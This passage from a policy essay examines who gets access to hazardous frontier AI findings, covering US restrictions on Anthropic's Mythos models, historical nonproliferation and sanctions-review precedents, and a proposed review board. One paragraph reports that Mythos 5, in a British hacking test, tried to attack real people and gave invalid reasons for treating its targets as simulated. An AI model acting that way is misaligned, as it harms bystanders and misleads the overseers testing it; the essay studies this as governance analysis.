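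By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it had released to approved partners on September 1 without first giving it to the British institute. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time the institute had not received a major model before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision and that ENISA did not have the model either.

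| Period in 2026 | American organisations | Britain's AI Security Institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | Most places in the preview | Tested the preview | No access, despite the Commission's requests |
| June 1–12 | A few received Mythos 5 on June 9 | Helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch | Offer of access, terms not settled |
| June 12–26 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off; some kept the preview | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off | Offer on hold |
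| July and August | More than 100 allowed to use Mythos 5 | Testing Mythos 5 by July | Still waiting |
| September | Some received Mythos 5.1 before launch | No Mythos 5.1 before launch | Testing Mythos 5, without Mythos 5.1 |

It is unclear whether the British institute or ENISA had received Mythos 5.1 by December. The September delay alone could have left them well behind, since Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in less than three months.

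### The unpublished American framework

Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed US agencies to design a voluntary framework under which AI developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the order does not require a licence or advance clearance.

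As RUSI explains, a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and the US government sees those models before any other organisation or country. An ally could therefore have to wait for a model even if nothing in the framework stopped the company from sharing it later.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and chose not to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that prominent groups from the left and right asked for its release in September. The framework was still secret on October 13. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers,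 who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

Britain's institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and ENISA had access to the model by September 10 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). Both happened after the administration had reportedly finished the framework, so a complete ban on sharing advanced models with foreign governments seems unlikely, unless GPT-6 Astra fell outside the framework or OpenAI received an exception. The framework could still require permission for each model or country.

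US officials may have told Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 from Britain, or the company may have done so on its own to avoid another clash with the administration. British officials feared that American companies were deferring to Washington. Because the framework is secret, Britain cannot tell whether to complain to Anthropic or to the US government.

A government can claim access more openly through legislation. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act let the AI Office request information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models, under conditions that anyone can read. RUSI considers the contrast with less open arrangements the central issue. But those powers belong to the AI Office, so ENISA, a separate agency, had to negotiate for access.

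### Who decided, and on what criteria

Anthropic chose which foreign recipients got access to its Mythos models until June 12, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took over the decision by letter. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision. Licence applications normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Kessler said such letters do not require the other departments' approval, according to S&P Global (2026).

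Asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House, Kessler also said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. For the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Yet Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached that view only after June 12. If they held it earlier, Lutnick either overrode his own department's experts or acted on evidence they did not have.

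The directive's stated criterion was nationality. A critic writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that it shut out French and British defenders of critical infrastructure but did nothing about American cybercriminals. In the government's defence, officials can apply a nationality rule within hours, whereas checking each foreign user's intentions would take much longer. The letter also allowed for licences, so in principle officials could have readmitted approved foreigners individually. But the company could enforce the rule only by cutting off everyone, which made it a poor fit for a model already on general sale.

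The criteria for trusted organisations were also unclear. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. OpenAI was subject to the same system when it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Anthropic responded by proposing written criteria for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. A need-to-know review board could use the same criteria. In the hospital case, the change to the model would score high for adding to an attacker's abilities and for ease of use, and lower for breadth if it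 worked only on hospital networks. A board would have to add criteria for whose systems are exposed and how fast those owners can install a repair, which the draft doesn't cover.

Anthropic also promised to tell the US government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to share its reports on attackers before publishing them. The announcement contains no similar promise to other governments. If researchers find a worse jailbreak, the US government will probably hear first, and British or Zambian officials will learn of it when Anthropic or the US government chooses to tell them.

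#### Getting a decision changed

Anthropic's technical staff met US officials virtually every day after the letter arrived, and the company could offer to repair the safeguards. The negotiations worked, though they depended on goodwill between parties already fighting in court over a separate Pentagon blacklisting. Foreign governments had much less to bargain with. Britain could not repair Fable 5, and ENISA had no established procedure for asking the Commerce Department to reconsider. They could lobby and wait for Anthropic's negotiations to succeed.

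### What one state's control achieved

The American decision took effect within hours because one official could sign it and the company obeyed American law. A council that needed a majority, or the agreement of rival powers, might have taken days to decide. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, the quick decision could have prevented serious attacks, though nobody outside the government can say whether it did.

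An international body could act as fast if it gave one person time-limited emergency powers, as both of MIRI's draft agreements do. Lutnick's order gave other countries no end date. It lasted only 18 days, but with a deadline, allied defenders would have known how long they had to manage without the models.

A single state is also a poor judge when it has its own use for the capability. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An excluded state therefore has reason to suspect that officials restricted the models to protect those operations. The report does not show that they did, and the quick reversal suggests otherwise, but the officials who could answer the suspicion also keep the operations secret.

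This kind of control may also weaken over time. After the shutdown, British companies announced plans for a fully domestic advanced model, and RUSI expects countries in the global South to rely more on models they can download, many of them Chinese. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that many Chinese systems have weaker safeguards than Fable 5 and will probably match its abilities within months. American export controls do not cover those systems. CEPA's forecast may be too confident, but a government that cuts off its allies' access gives them a reason to look for a supplier it cannot control.

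The United States can lose information too. In July, during a British test of Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) reconstructed the test and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Developers and governments everywhere, including in Washington, could use that result. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before its launch, so the same team could not check whether the new version had the problem until approved partners were already using it.

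## What excluded states object to, and what they have done

After the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, allied governments lobbied for access and British companies announced plans for a domestic model. Other excluded states have refused to sign treaties, withheld something the insiders needed, or built the forbidden technology themselves. Their complaints have changed little since 1946: that insiders turn a temporary lead into permanent higher status, that secrecy protects a military or commercial advantage, that nobody warns the people in danger, and that contributors get nothing back.

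### A monopoly released in stages

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission for an international authority that would control uranium and run the plants capable of making bomb material. A 1972 study for the US Congress describes how the United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages. At first, other governments would receive only what they needed to understand the proposals. They would receive more once states had ratified a treaty and the authority was ready to take over a particular activity. The United States promised to destroy its bombs when effective safeguards existed, but never gave a timetable.

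The consultants who drafted the original American scheme had not wanted to discuss stages, because they thought implying distrust of other countries was bad tactics. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, was among those who insisted that they do so. He argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets stronger.

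Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that states ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up controls, the reverse of Baruch's order. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that Baruch's plan protected the American monopoly "in a veiled form" and denied the equal rights of states. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Forty-second Plenary Meeting* (1946), he added that "science and scientists cannot be shut up in a box". Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the Soviets also argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others.

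Part of this objection was tactical. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviets also accepted only periodic inspections of declared sites and offered almost nothing on hidden ones. The commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan. A fairer timetable would probably not have changed the outcome.

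The complaint about the timetable was still valid. If a need-to-know review board promised Zambia the full hospital finding "when it is safe", nobody could hold the board to its promise. It would be better for the board to set a date or a condition outsiders could check, such as 90 per cent of exposed hospitals having installed the repair.

American officials also disagreed about how long secrecy would work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviets would need 20 years, while Bush and the chemist James Conant estimated three to four. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, helped by spies inside the American project. Anyone who believed Groves had little reason to hurry towards an agreement. A board that overestimated how long rivals would take to rediscover the hospital method could also see little reason to hurry.

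Secrecy can weaken even a sensible rule. The American scheme proposed keeping thorium out of reactors but did not explain why, because it was still secret that a reactor can turn the metal into a form of uranium usable in bombs. Other governments had to accept the rule on trust, while their physicists could guess that thorium was worth studying. An unexplained instruction to disconnect a particular hospital machine would also have to be taken on trust, and would hint at where the hazard lay. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, conclude from the Baruch Plan that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful role in such efforts.

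### India and a rank without an end date

Norway resented its second-class treatment over a single document, Iraq's weapons declaration, while India objected to a treaty, the NPT, that would rank states for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union presented a draft of the treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967, after nearly a year of talks with their allies. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, responded on September 28.

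Trivedi agreed that nuclear weapons should not spread, but wanted the existing nuclear powers to stop making more. The draft non-proliferation treaty forbade all other states to build a bomb and required only good intentions from the nuclear powers. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) quotes his objection that there is no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". Trivedi also pointed out that the draft barred a nuclear power from helping a non-nuclear state make weapons, but not from helping another nuclear power.

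*NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968), an internal Indian note, lists the government's public objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: it did not stop nuclear powers from expanding their arsenals, had no purposeful link to disarmament, would hamper civilian nuclear work, and imposed inspections only on states without nuclear weapons. The same month, in *instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) advised the prime minister to judge the treaty by India's own interests.

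*NPT@50*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, concludes from such papers that talk of principle disguised national interests. China had begun testing nuclear weapons in 1964, and many Indians wanted a bomb in response. But principle and interest are hard to separate here. Haksar's private note also recalls that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was "unequal and discriminatory". The NPT was unequal because it let China keep its weapons and denied them to India, and many Indian officials thought this was dangerous too.

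The NPT originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and in May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices. Singh (1998), then an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that the extension had legitimised five countries' arsenals "in perpetuity" and left India no choice. The claim that India had no choice is weak, since it had first tested a device in 1974. Still, the indefinite extension removed a date on which India could have hoped for better terms.

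The best reply to India is that an unequal treaty can make even its lower-ranked members safer. A state that gives up the bomb gains some assurance that its neighbours will do the same, and help with civilian nuclear technology. By 2012 the NPT had 189 members (Carnegie Endowment, 2012), and only four countries besides the recognised five are believed to have nuclear weapons today. Most governments evidently preferred a lower rank to a world with many more nuclear powers.

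That reply does not remove the resentment. The Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* points out that Indian officials had called the system a form of "apartheid" since the late 1960s, and argues that perceived unfairness affects politics whether or not one accepts the accusation. This is a reason for a review board to give every designated seat and tier of access an expiry date, and to publish the test a state must pass to move up.

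### Export controls and a suspicion of commerce

The Australia Group is an informal club of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates export controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, germs and equipment, and each government then decides which exports to license. The Group meets in private and decides by consensus.

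Developing states including Iran, Pakistan and Cuba have long complained that the Australia Group's export controls break a promise in the Biological Weapons Convention. Article X gives the treaty's members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A vaccine maker in a country outside the Group may need a licence for a fermenter that a competitor inside it can buy easily. Critics therefore see the controls as protecting rich countries' biotechnology companies as well as their security. During negotiations in the 1990s on a protocol to strengthen the treaty, several of these states sought a way to review refused exports. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

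Members of the Group answer that Article III of the same treaty forbids states from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, so they must check where dangerous goods are going. Joining the treaty proves little about a buyer's intentions, since the Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Members also say they refuse few applications, which may be true, but the figures leave out companies that never apply because they expect a refusal.

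India once criticized the Group but joined it in 2018. Admission can turn a capable opponent into a participant, but it does little for a country whose vaccine industry is too small for it to have any prospect of joining. A review board could meet part of the commercial complaint by publishing how many access requests it refuses, its reasons, and which regions the requests came from.

Companies may also distrust the states that seek membership. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn that governments might use an international monitoring body to obtain leading companies' technology. A board would have to show outsiders that secrecy was not protecting a company's lead, and show the company that members would not use their access to copy its models.

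### The people nobody warned

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination on their shoes and established that it had come from outside the plant. The Soviet government publicly admitted the accident only that evening, after Sweden had asked about it. By then, neighbouring countries had lost two days in which they could have tested milk and advised people what to eat.

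Other countries needed to know that a release had happened, where and when it happened, and what it contained. The Soviet Union could have told them this without fully explaining the accident or revealing the reactor's military history. It did have nuclear secrets to protect, and a government can reasonably want to confirm the facts before causing alarm.

In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It obliges a state to notify, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that an accident may affect and to give them the information they need to limit the harm. A review board could adopt a similar duty to warn health ministries within a fixed number of days unless its members voted to delay. One difficulty is that attackers may learn from a warning about an AI hazard, which is not a risk with radiation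 warnings. Members could therefore extend the deadline while a fix was being prepared, but they would have to vote again each time.

### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO's flu network in late 2006, when the virus had killed more people there than in any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. Companies received virus material free through the network, then sold vaccines at prices poorer countries could not afford, and in a pandemic those countries might be unable to buy any.

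Other governments and many flu scientists replied that withholding samples put everyone at risk, including Indonesians, because researchers could not watch for dangerous changes in viruses they never received. A sample is also of little use without the laboratories and factories that turn it into a vaccine. Both points are correct, but neither justified asking Indonesia to contribute to a vaccine that its people might not get. When a different flu virus caused a pandemic in 2009, wealthy countries used advance contracts to buy most of the early vaccine.

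#### The terms of the 2011 framework

Four years of negotiation produced the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It covers flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal flu or other diseases. Laboratories in the WHO network should not seek patents on the virus material they receive. A company outside the network must sign a contract with WHO before receiving any.

Makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments. They can donate at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, reserve the same share for WHO at affordable prices, or make either promise for antiviral drugs. They can also license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries, either for a fair royalty or for none. Companies that use the network also pay WHO about $28 million a year in total, about half of the network's estimated cost. WHO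 spends much of the money on laboratories and preparedness in poorer countries.

Indonesia did not win ownership of its viruses or a guaranteed supply of vaccine. The vaccine goes to WHO, which distributes it according to need. This is reasonable, because a country may face a dangerous outbreak without ever having supplied a useful sample. But the contracts are untested, since no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011. In an emergency, a country with vaccine factories might ban exports before the promised doses left.

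#### The unfinished annex

The framework did not help with Covid-19, because it is not flu. WHO records that its members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make about 20 per cent of their pandemic products available to WHO, at least half of that as donations. Governments left the details of exchanging pathogens for products to an annex, which they must adopt before they can sign the agreement.

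In May 2026, WHO member states gave negotiators another year to agree on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two models that delegates discussed in July, one from the Africa Group and one from the EU. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, existing genetic databases and binding contracts. They differ on where laboratories would keep samples and genetic data, when laboratories could pass them on, and when recipients would owe something in return.

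Delegates also disagree about whether to write complete standard contracts into the annex or to set minimum terms and let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer. More than 80 states had submitted drafts of standard contracts by December 2025. By September delegates still had not settled which pathogens the annex would cover, including whether to exclude flu (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November they reaffirmed their aim of finishing in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

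The argument over genetic data is the most relevant to hazardous AI findings. Indonesia could withhold a virus sample until others agreed to its terms. Once a virus's genetic sequence is in an open database, a company may be able to start designing a vaccine without asking for the sample. A country that reported an AI finding would lose its bargaining power just as fast, so it would want the board to settle the terms of exchange before it reported anything.

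### Britain's bomb

Britain once had a share in American nuclear decisions but later lost it. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use an atomic bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. They also agreed not to pass information to third parties unless both consented. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian oversaw the work from Washington.

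The committee resembled a small need-to-know review board. Scientists working on the same part of the project could exchange information fully, but sharing the design of large production plants needed the committee's approval. In July 1945 its minutes recorded Britain's consent to the bombing of Japan.

On August 1, 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred officials from giving other countries secret data on making atomic weapons or their fuel, with no exception for Britain. The Quebec Agreement was secret, and most members of Congress had never seen it. Senator Brien McMahon, the law's sponsor, reportedly told Winston Churchill later that the law would have been different if they had. According to the congressional study, the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had also hardened attitudes in Congress.

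British ministers formally decided to build a bomb in January 1947, and Britain tested one off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952. The decision followed the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but the timing alone does not show that the Act caused it. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin had argued for a bomb largely on the grounds of Britain's status, which exclusion had damaged. At a meeting in October 1946, he said that he did not want any successor to be spoken to by an American secretary of state as he had just been.

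However, British scientists had studied the bomb since 1940, and in December 1945, eight months before the Act, ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium. Ministers also feared the Soviet Union and doubted that the United States would always defend Britain. Exclusion therefore does much more to explain why Britain built its bomb largely alone than why it wanted one.

Continued sharing might still have produced a different result. In 1949 the American and British governments discussed concentrating production in the United States and giving Britain some of the weapons. The talks failed after British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs in early 1950 for passing secrets to Moscow. Fuchs's case is also the best argument for the American restrictions, because Britain, whose exclusion seemed unfair, had unknowingly sent a spy to the American project's main laboratory as part of its wartime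 mission.

The United States changed its law in 1958 and resumed close nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had by then tested a hydrogen bomb. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed in response to India's 1974 test, exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade. Both countries regained access after building what others had refused to share. A board that admitted states only after they had rediscovered a finding themselves would give every capable excluded state a reason to attempt the research.

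Such an outsider would need far less time than Britain did, because rediscovering the cheap change to the hospital model would not require uranium, reactors or thousands of workers.

### What governments have said about AI

Governments of countries behind the leaders in AI have mostly asked for technology and a say in its rules. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, South Africa, China and Russia, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations, with help for developing countries to build their own capabilities. That April, African governments meeting in Kigali had endorsed a declaration on AI that prioritised computing power, data and skilled workers and included plans for a $60 billion investment fund. A government with few AI engineers may sensibly want these first, but such statements leave open who should read a finding that would help attackers.

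At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The action plan China released there called for sharing information about AI safety threats and developing ways to respond to emergencies. By contrast, US representative Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected all efforts to put AI under centralised international control.

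China's own rules fit poorly with its appeal for sharing. Since September 2021, companies have had to report weaknesses in their software and network equipment to the government within two days of learning about them. The same rules forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. If a Chinese researcher found the hospital weakness, Beijing might learn of it within days, while Zambia's health ministry would depend on Beijing or the supplier for a warning. American secrecy laws can have the same effect.

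In November, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* on how well 24 countries were prepared for such risks. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, and state that the report represents no country's position. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The contributors, who included people from African and Arab technology bodies, also found clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders.

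Qiao and colleagues want joint incident reporting, and testing tools and case studies that more countries can use. They would divide responsibility according to each participant's control over models, access to information and ability to respond. These criteria are sensible for deciding who must fix a problem, but they leave out who is exposed to it. In the hospital case, using them to decide who hears about the problem would favour Japan and China and leave Zambia among the last to be told.

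### What a board could offer in return

A board would need to offer different things to different excluded states. Zambia mainly needs protection, whereas India has many skilled engineers and could probably find some hazardous methods itself. The entries below are rough judgements about what each country would gain if it had no permanent seat.

| Offer | Value to Zambia | Value to India |
|---|---|---|
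| A warning within a fixed number of days | High, if hospitals can act on it | Moderate, since Indian laboratories might find the weakness first |
| Free repairs and help installing them | High, especially for old equipment | High for hospitals, but no answer to the complaint about rank |
| Training for a national testing team | Helpful in later cases | Low |
| A rotating seat | Influence for a short time, then a long wait | Modest for a country that wants lasting status |
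| A published route to full access | Of little use for years | High |

Rotating seats are easy to promise but give each state little influence. If Africa's 54 countries shared four seats equally, with one-year terms, each would serve once every thirteen and a half years. Zambia, for example, would get more from a guaranteed right to speak whenever a finding affected its hospitals.

Repairs would be the most valuable offer to Zambia, and the flu framework is a possible model for securing them. A supplier that wanted early access to a finding would first have to sign a contract with the board. The contract might require it to provide the repair free to hospitals in poorer countries, support older versions of its software, or send engineers to install the repair. Suppliers and AI companies could also pay an annual fee, which the board would spend on training. A supplier might refuse to sign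 and wait for the public warning, but its own customers would remain exposed for longer, and rivals that had signed could advertise their early access.

Excluded states could also contribute. Zambian hospitals could report the first signs of an attack, supply copies of old software for testing, and tell the board when a repair failed. This would help other countries' hospitals, though it would not give Zambia Indonesia's bargaining power. The board could promise to send any state that reports an attack the best available defensive instructions the same day.

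Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify whether countries enforce minimum AI standards. Its board would include both leading AI countries and others. Developing countries could reduce the cost of membership by using the organisation's inspectors to monitor companies. Members could restrict trade in AI products with countries that failed certification, which would give Zambia a strong reason to join even if it considered the arrangement unfair. A review board should not make hospital repairs conditional on compliance in other areas.

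Any of these promises could fail, as the one made to Britain did, if a member's parliament later passed a law against sharing. The board's founders would therefore have to publish the promises, get national parliaments to approve them, and change conflicting secrecy laws before the first finding arrived. India would still have to decide whether a credible route to full access was worth more than searching for the method independently, and the search would be hard to resist if it took a week and the route took ten years.

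## How a secret decision can be challenged

Suppose the board restricts the hospital finding and tells Zambia's health ministry only that a hazard exists, that a repair will follow, and that it will review the restriction in ninety days. The ministry believes its engineers need the method. To prove the board wrong, the ministry would have to show that sharing the method would prevent more harm than it caused. It cannot do that without knowing what the method is or how easily criminals could use it.

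A researcher at the Japanese institute that made the finding would know how to change the model, but might not know why the board expects attackers to use the change if that judgement rests on secret intelligence. Members of NSABB, the American biosecurity board, were in this position in 2012, when they had to accept a classified briefing without being able to verify it.

Zambia still knows facts the board does not, such as which machines its hospitals cannot switch off. It can also tell when the board has missed its own deadline. A useful appeal procedure would let Zambia argue from what it knows and have an independent reviewer check the information it cannot see. The UN created such a procedure after European judges objected to its use of secret evidence against terrorism suspects.

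### The Kadi cases

In 1999 the UN Security Council ordered all states to freeze the Taliban's assets, and it later extended the sanctions to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida and their associates. A committee of all fifteen Council members kept the list. A government would propose a name, often based on intelligence it would not share, and the committee added the name without a hearing if no member objected within a short period, at first 48 hours. People who wanted to get off the list had to persuade a government to take up their case, and any committee member could block the removal.

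In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe. The European Union froze those assets through its own regulation. Kadi denied supporting terrorism and sued in the EU courts that December.

The lower court ruled against Kadi in 2005. It reasoned that reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the Security Council, which it could do only against the few rules of international law that bind everyone without exception. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed. It held that an EU regulation must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN decision, though it claimed no power over the Council itself. The EU had never told Kadi the evidence against him, so he could not answer it and judges could not assess it. The court left the freeze in place for three months to give the EU time to correct its procedure.

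The European Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, invited Kadi to comment, and kept him on the EU's list. Kadi sued again and won in 2010. The Court of Justice upheld the result in July 2013 and explained how judges should treat evidence that the person concerned may not see:

- The authority must give reasons specific enough for the person to answer.
- If the person disputes them, the authority must support at least one sufficient reason with evidence.
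- Judges may read secret evidence themselves, while the person receives only a summary.
- If the authority will not show the evidence even to the judges, they decide the case without it.

Most of the reasons against Kadi were specific enough, but nobody had produced evidence for them, so none could justify the freeze.

A review board could adopt all of these rules except the one about what happens when it loses a challenge. If judges wrongly unfreeze a bank account, officials can at least try to freeze it again, but a board cannot take back the hospital method once it is published. A board that cannot support its restriction should therefore have to warn Zambia and send it defensive instructions, but should not have to publish the method.

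### The UN Ombudsperson

After the 2008 judgment, European governments could not be sure of obeying both the Security Council and their own courts. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to be removed from the al-Qaida sanctions list, which now also covers Islamic State. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, started work in 2010.

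| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The Ombudsperson asks governments and UN experts what they know about the petitioner | 4 months, plus up to 2 |
| Dialogue | The Ombudsperson puts the case to the petitioner, hears the answers and writes a report with a recommendation | 2 months, plus up to 2 |
| Committee review | Committee members read the report and question the Ombudsperson | About 1 month |
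| Waiting period | A recommendation to remove the name takes effect at the end unless members stop it | 60 days |

The Ombudsperson asks whether the information available now provides a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the name on the list. A person who has left al-Qaida can therefore succeed in having their name removed.

At first the committee could ignore a recommendation. In June 2011 the Security Council changed the rule so that a recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the name. If they do not agree, any member can still refer the case to the Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, and the sanctions continue until the Council decides. One government could previously keep a person on the list without giving its reasons, but now it must convince the other fourteen members or raise the case openly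 with the Council.

The Ombudsperson cannot force any government to hand over evidence, but a government that withholds it risks losing because the Ombudsperson has to make a recommendation without it. By the early 2020s, about twenty states, most of them Western, had arrangements to share classified material with the office. The petitioner does not see that material or the full report.

By the early 2020s the office had completed roughly 90 cases, and about two-thirds had ended in removal from the list. The committee had not overturned any recommendation to remove a name. It removed Kadi, one of the successful petitioners, in October 2012, while the EU's last appeal against him was still pending. These figures are good evidence that one independent reviewer can change decisions that governments made in secret. They do not show that two-thirds of the whole list was wrong, since people with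 good cases are more likely to apply and some petitioners had changed their conduct since they were listed.

The office has weaknesses that a review board should avoid. It covers only one of the UN's sanctions lists. The UN has employed its Ombudspersons as consultants, and Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, who left the post in 2021, criticised the office's lack of institutional independence. The post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017. A board could appoint its reviewer for a single fixed term, with a deputy ready to take over.

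Delay would be a bigger problem, because the UN procedure can take nine months, or about thirteen with extensions, and most hospitals might have installed the repair by then. A board's reviewer could work much faster because the board would already have the file. Ten days might be enough to read it, question Zambia's engineers and write a recommendation. If the reviewer recommended a warning or defensive instructions, the recommendation could take effect after 48 hours unless the board overruled it. A recommendation to release the method should lead only to a new vote, because the board could not undo a release.

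### Iran and the documents it could not keep

Iran's complaint against the IAEA is closer than Kadi's to what a review board might hear, because it came from a state rather than an individual. From 2005, the IAEA received documents from the United States and other members suggesting that Iran had studied high explosives, a missile warhead and uranium processing in ways that pointed to a nuclear weapon. Iran called the documents forgeries.

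In August 2007 the IAEA agreed to give Iran access to the documentation, and Iran agreed to respond with its assessment. But the governments that had supplied the documents let the IAEA show Iran only some of them, and did not let it hand over copies of much of the material. In May 2008 Iran sent a reply of more than a hundred pages, in which it maintained that it could not be expected to refute documents it had not received.

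The Agency accepted part of this complaint. Its director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, repeatedly asked the suppliers to allow more sharing, and reported in 2009 that their restrictions made detailed discussions with Iran harder. He also acknowledged that the IAEA had limited ways to authenticate the documents. But he replied that the information came from several sources, was broadly consistent and was detailed enough to require an answer. Iran could have addressed much of it by letting inspectors meet the scientists and visit the workshops concerned.

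In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. Iran's complaint about procedure was fair, even though its denial was not credible. The secrecy also helped Iran by letting it keep arguing about the missing copies instead of answering questions.

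China could make a similar complaint if the board accused a Chinese developer of releasing a model it knew to be dangerous. The developer would know what tests it had run, so it could answer a specific allegation without seeing the whole file. To prevent an argument like Iran's, the board could refuse to rely on a government's evidence against another state unless that government also supplied a version the accused state could keep. Some governments would then submit less evidence. Zambia, unlike the Chinese developer, knows nothing about how the model was trained, so it could not reply to the board's technical case even with a fair summary.

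### A signed template for withholding

Navaie's procedure for contesting secrecy in AI research starts from the five-part template for justifying a restriction. The committee must sign the template, which ends with a date or condition for review.

The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unaffiliated with the study, and an outside expert in the field. When a result supports a decision to deploy a model, Navaie requires a more formal body with standing members and recorded minutes. Its chair must attest that members applied the criteria in good faith. Members sign the public log by name, so anyone challenging a decision knows whom to question.

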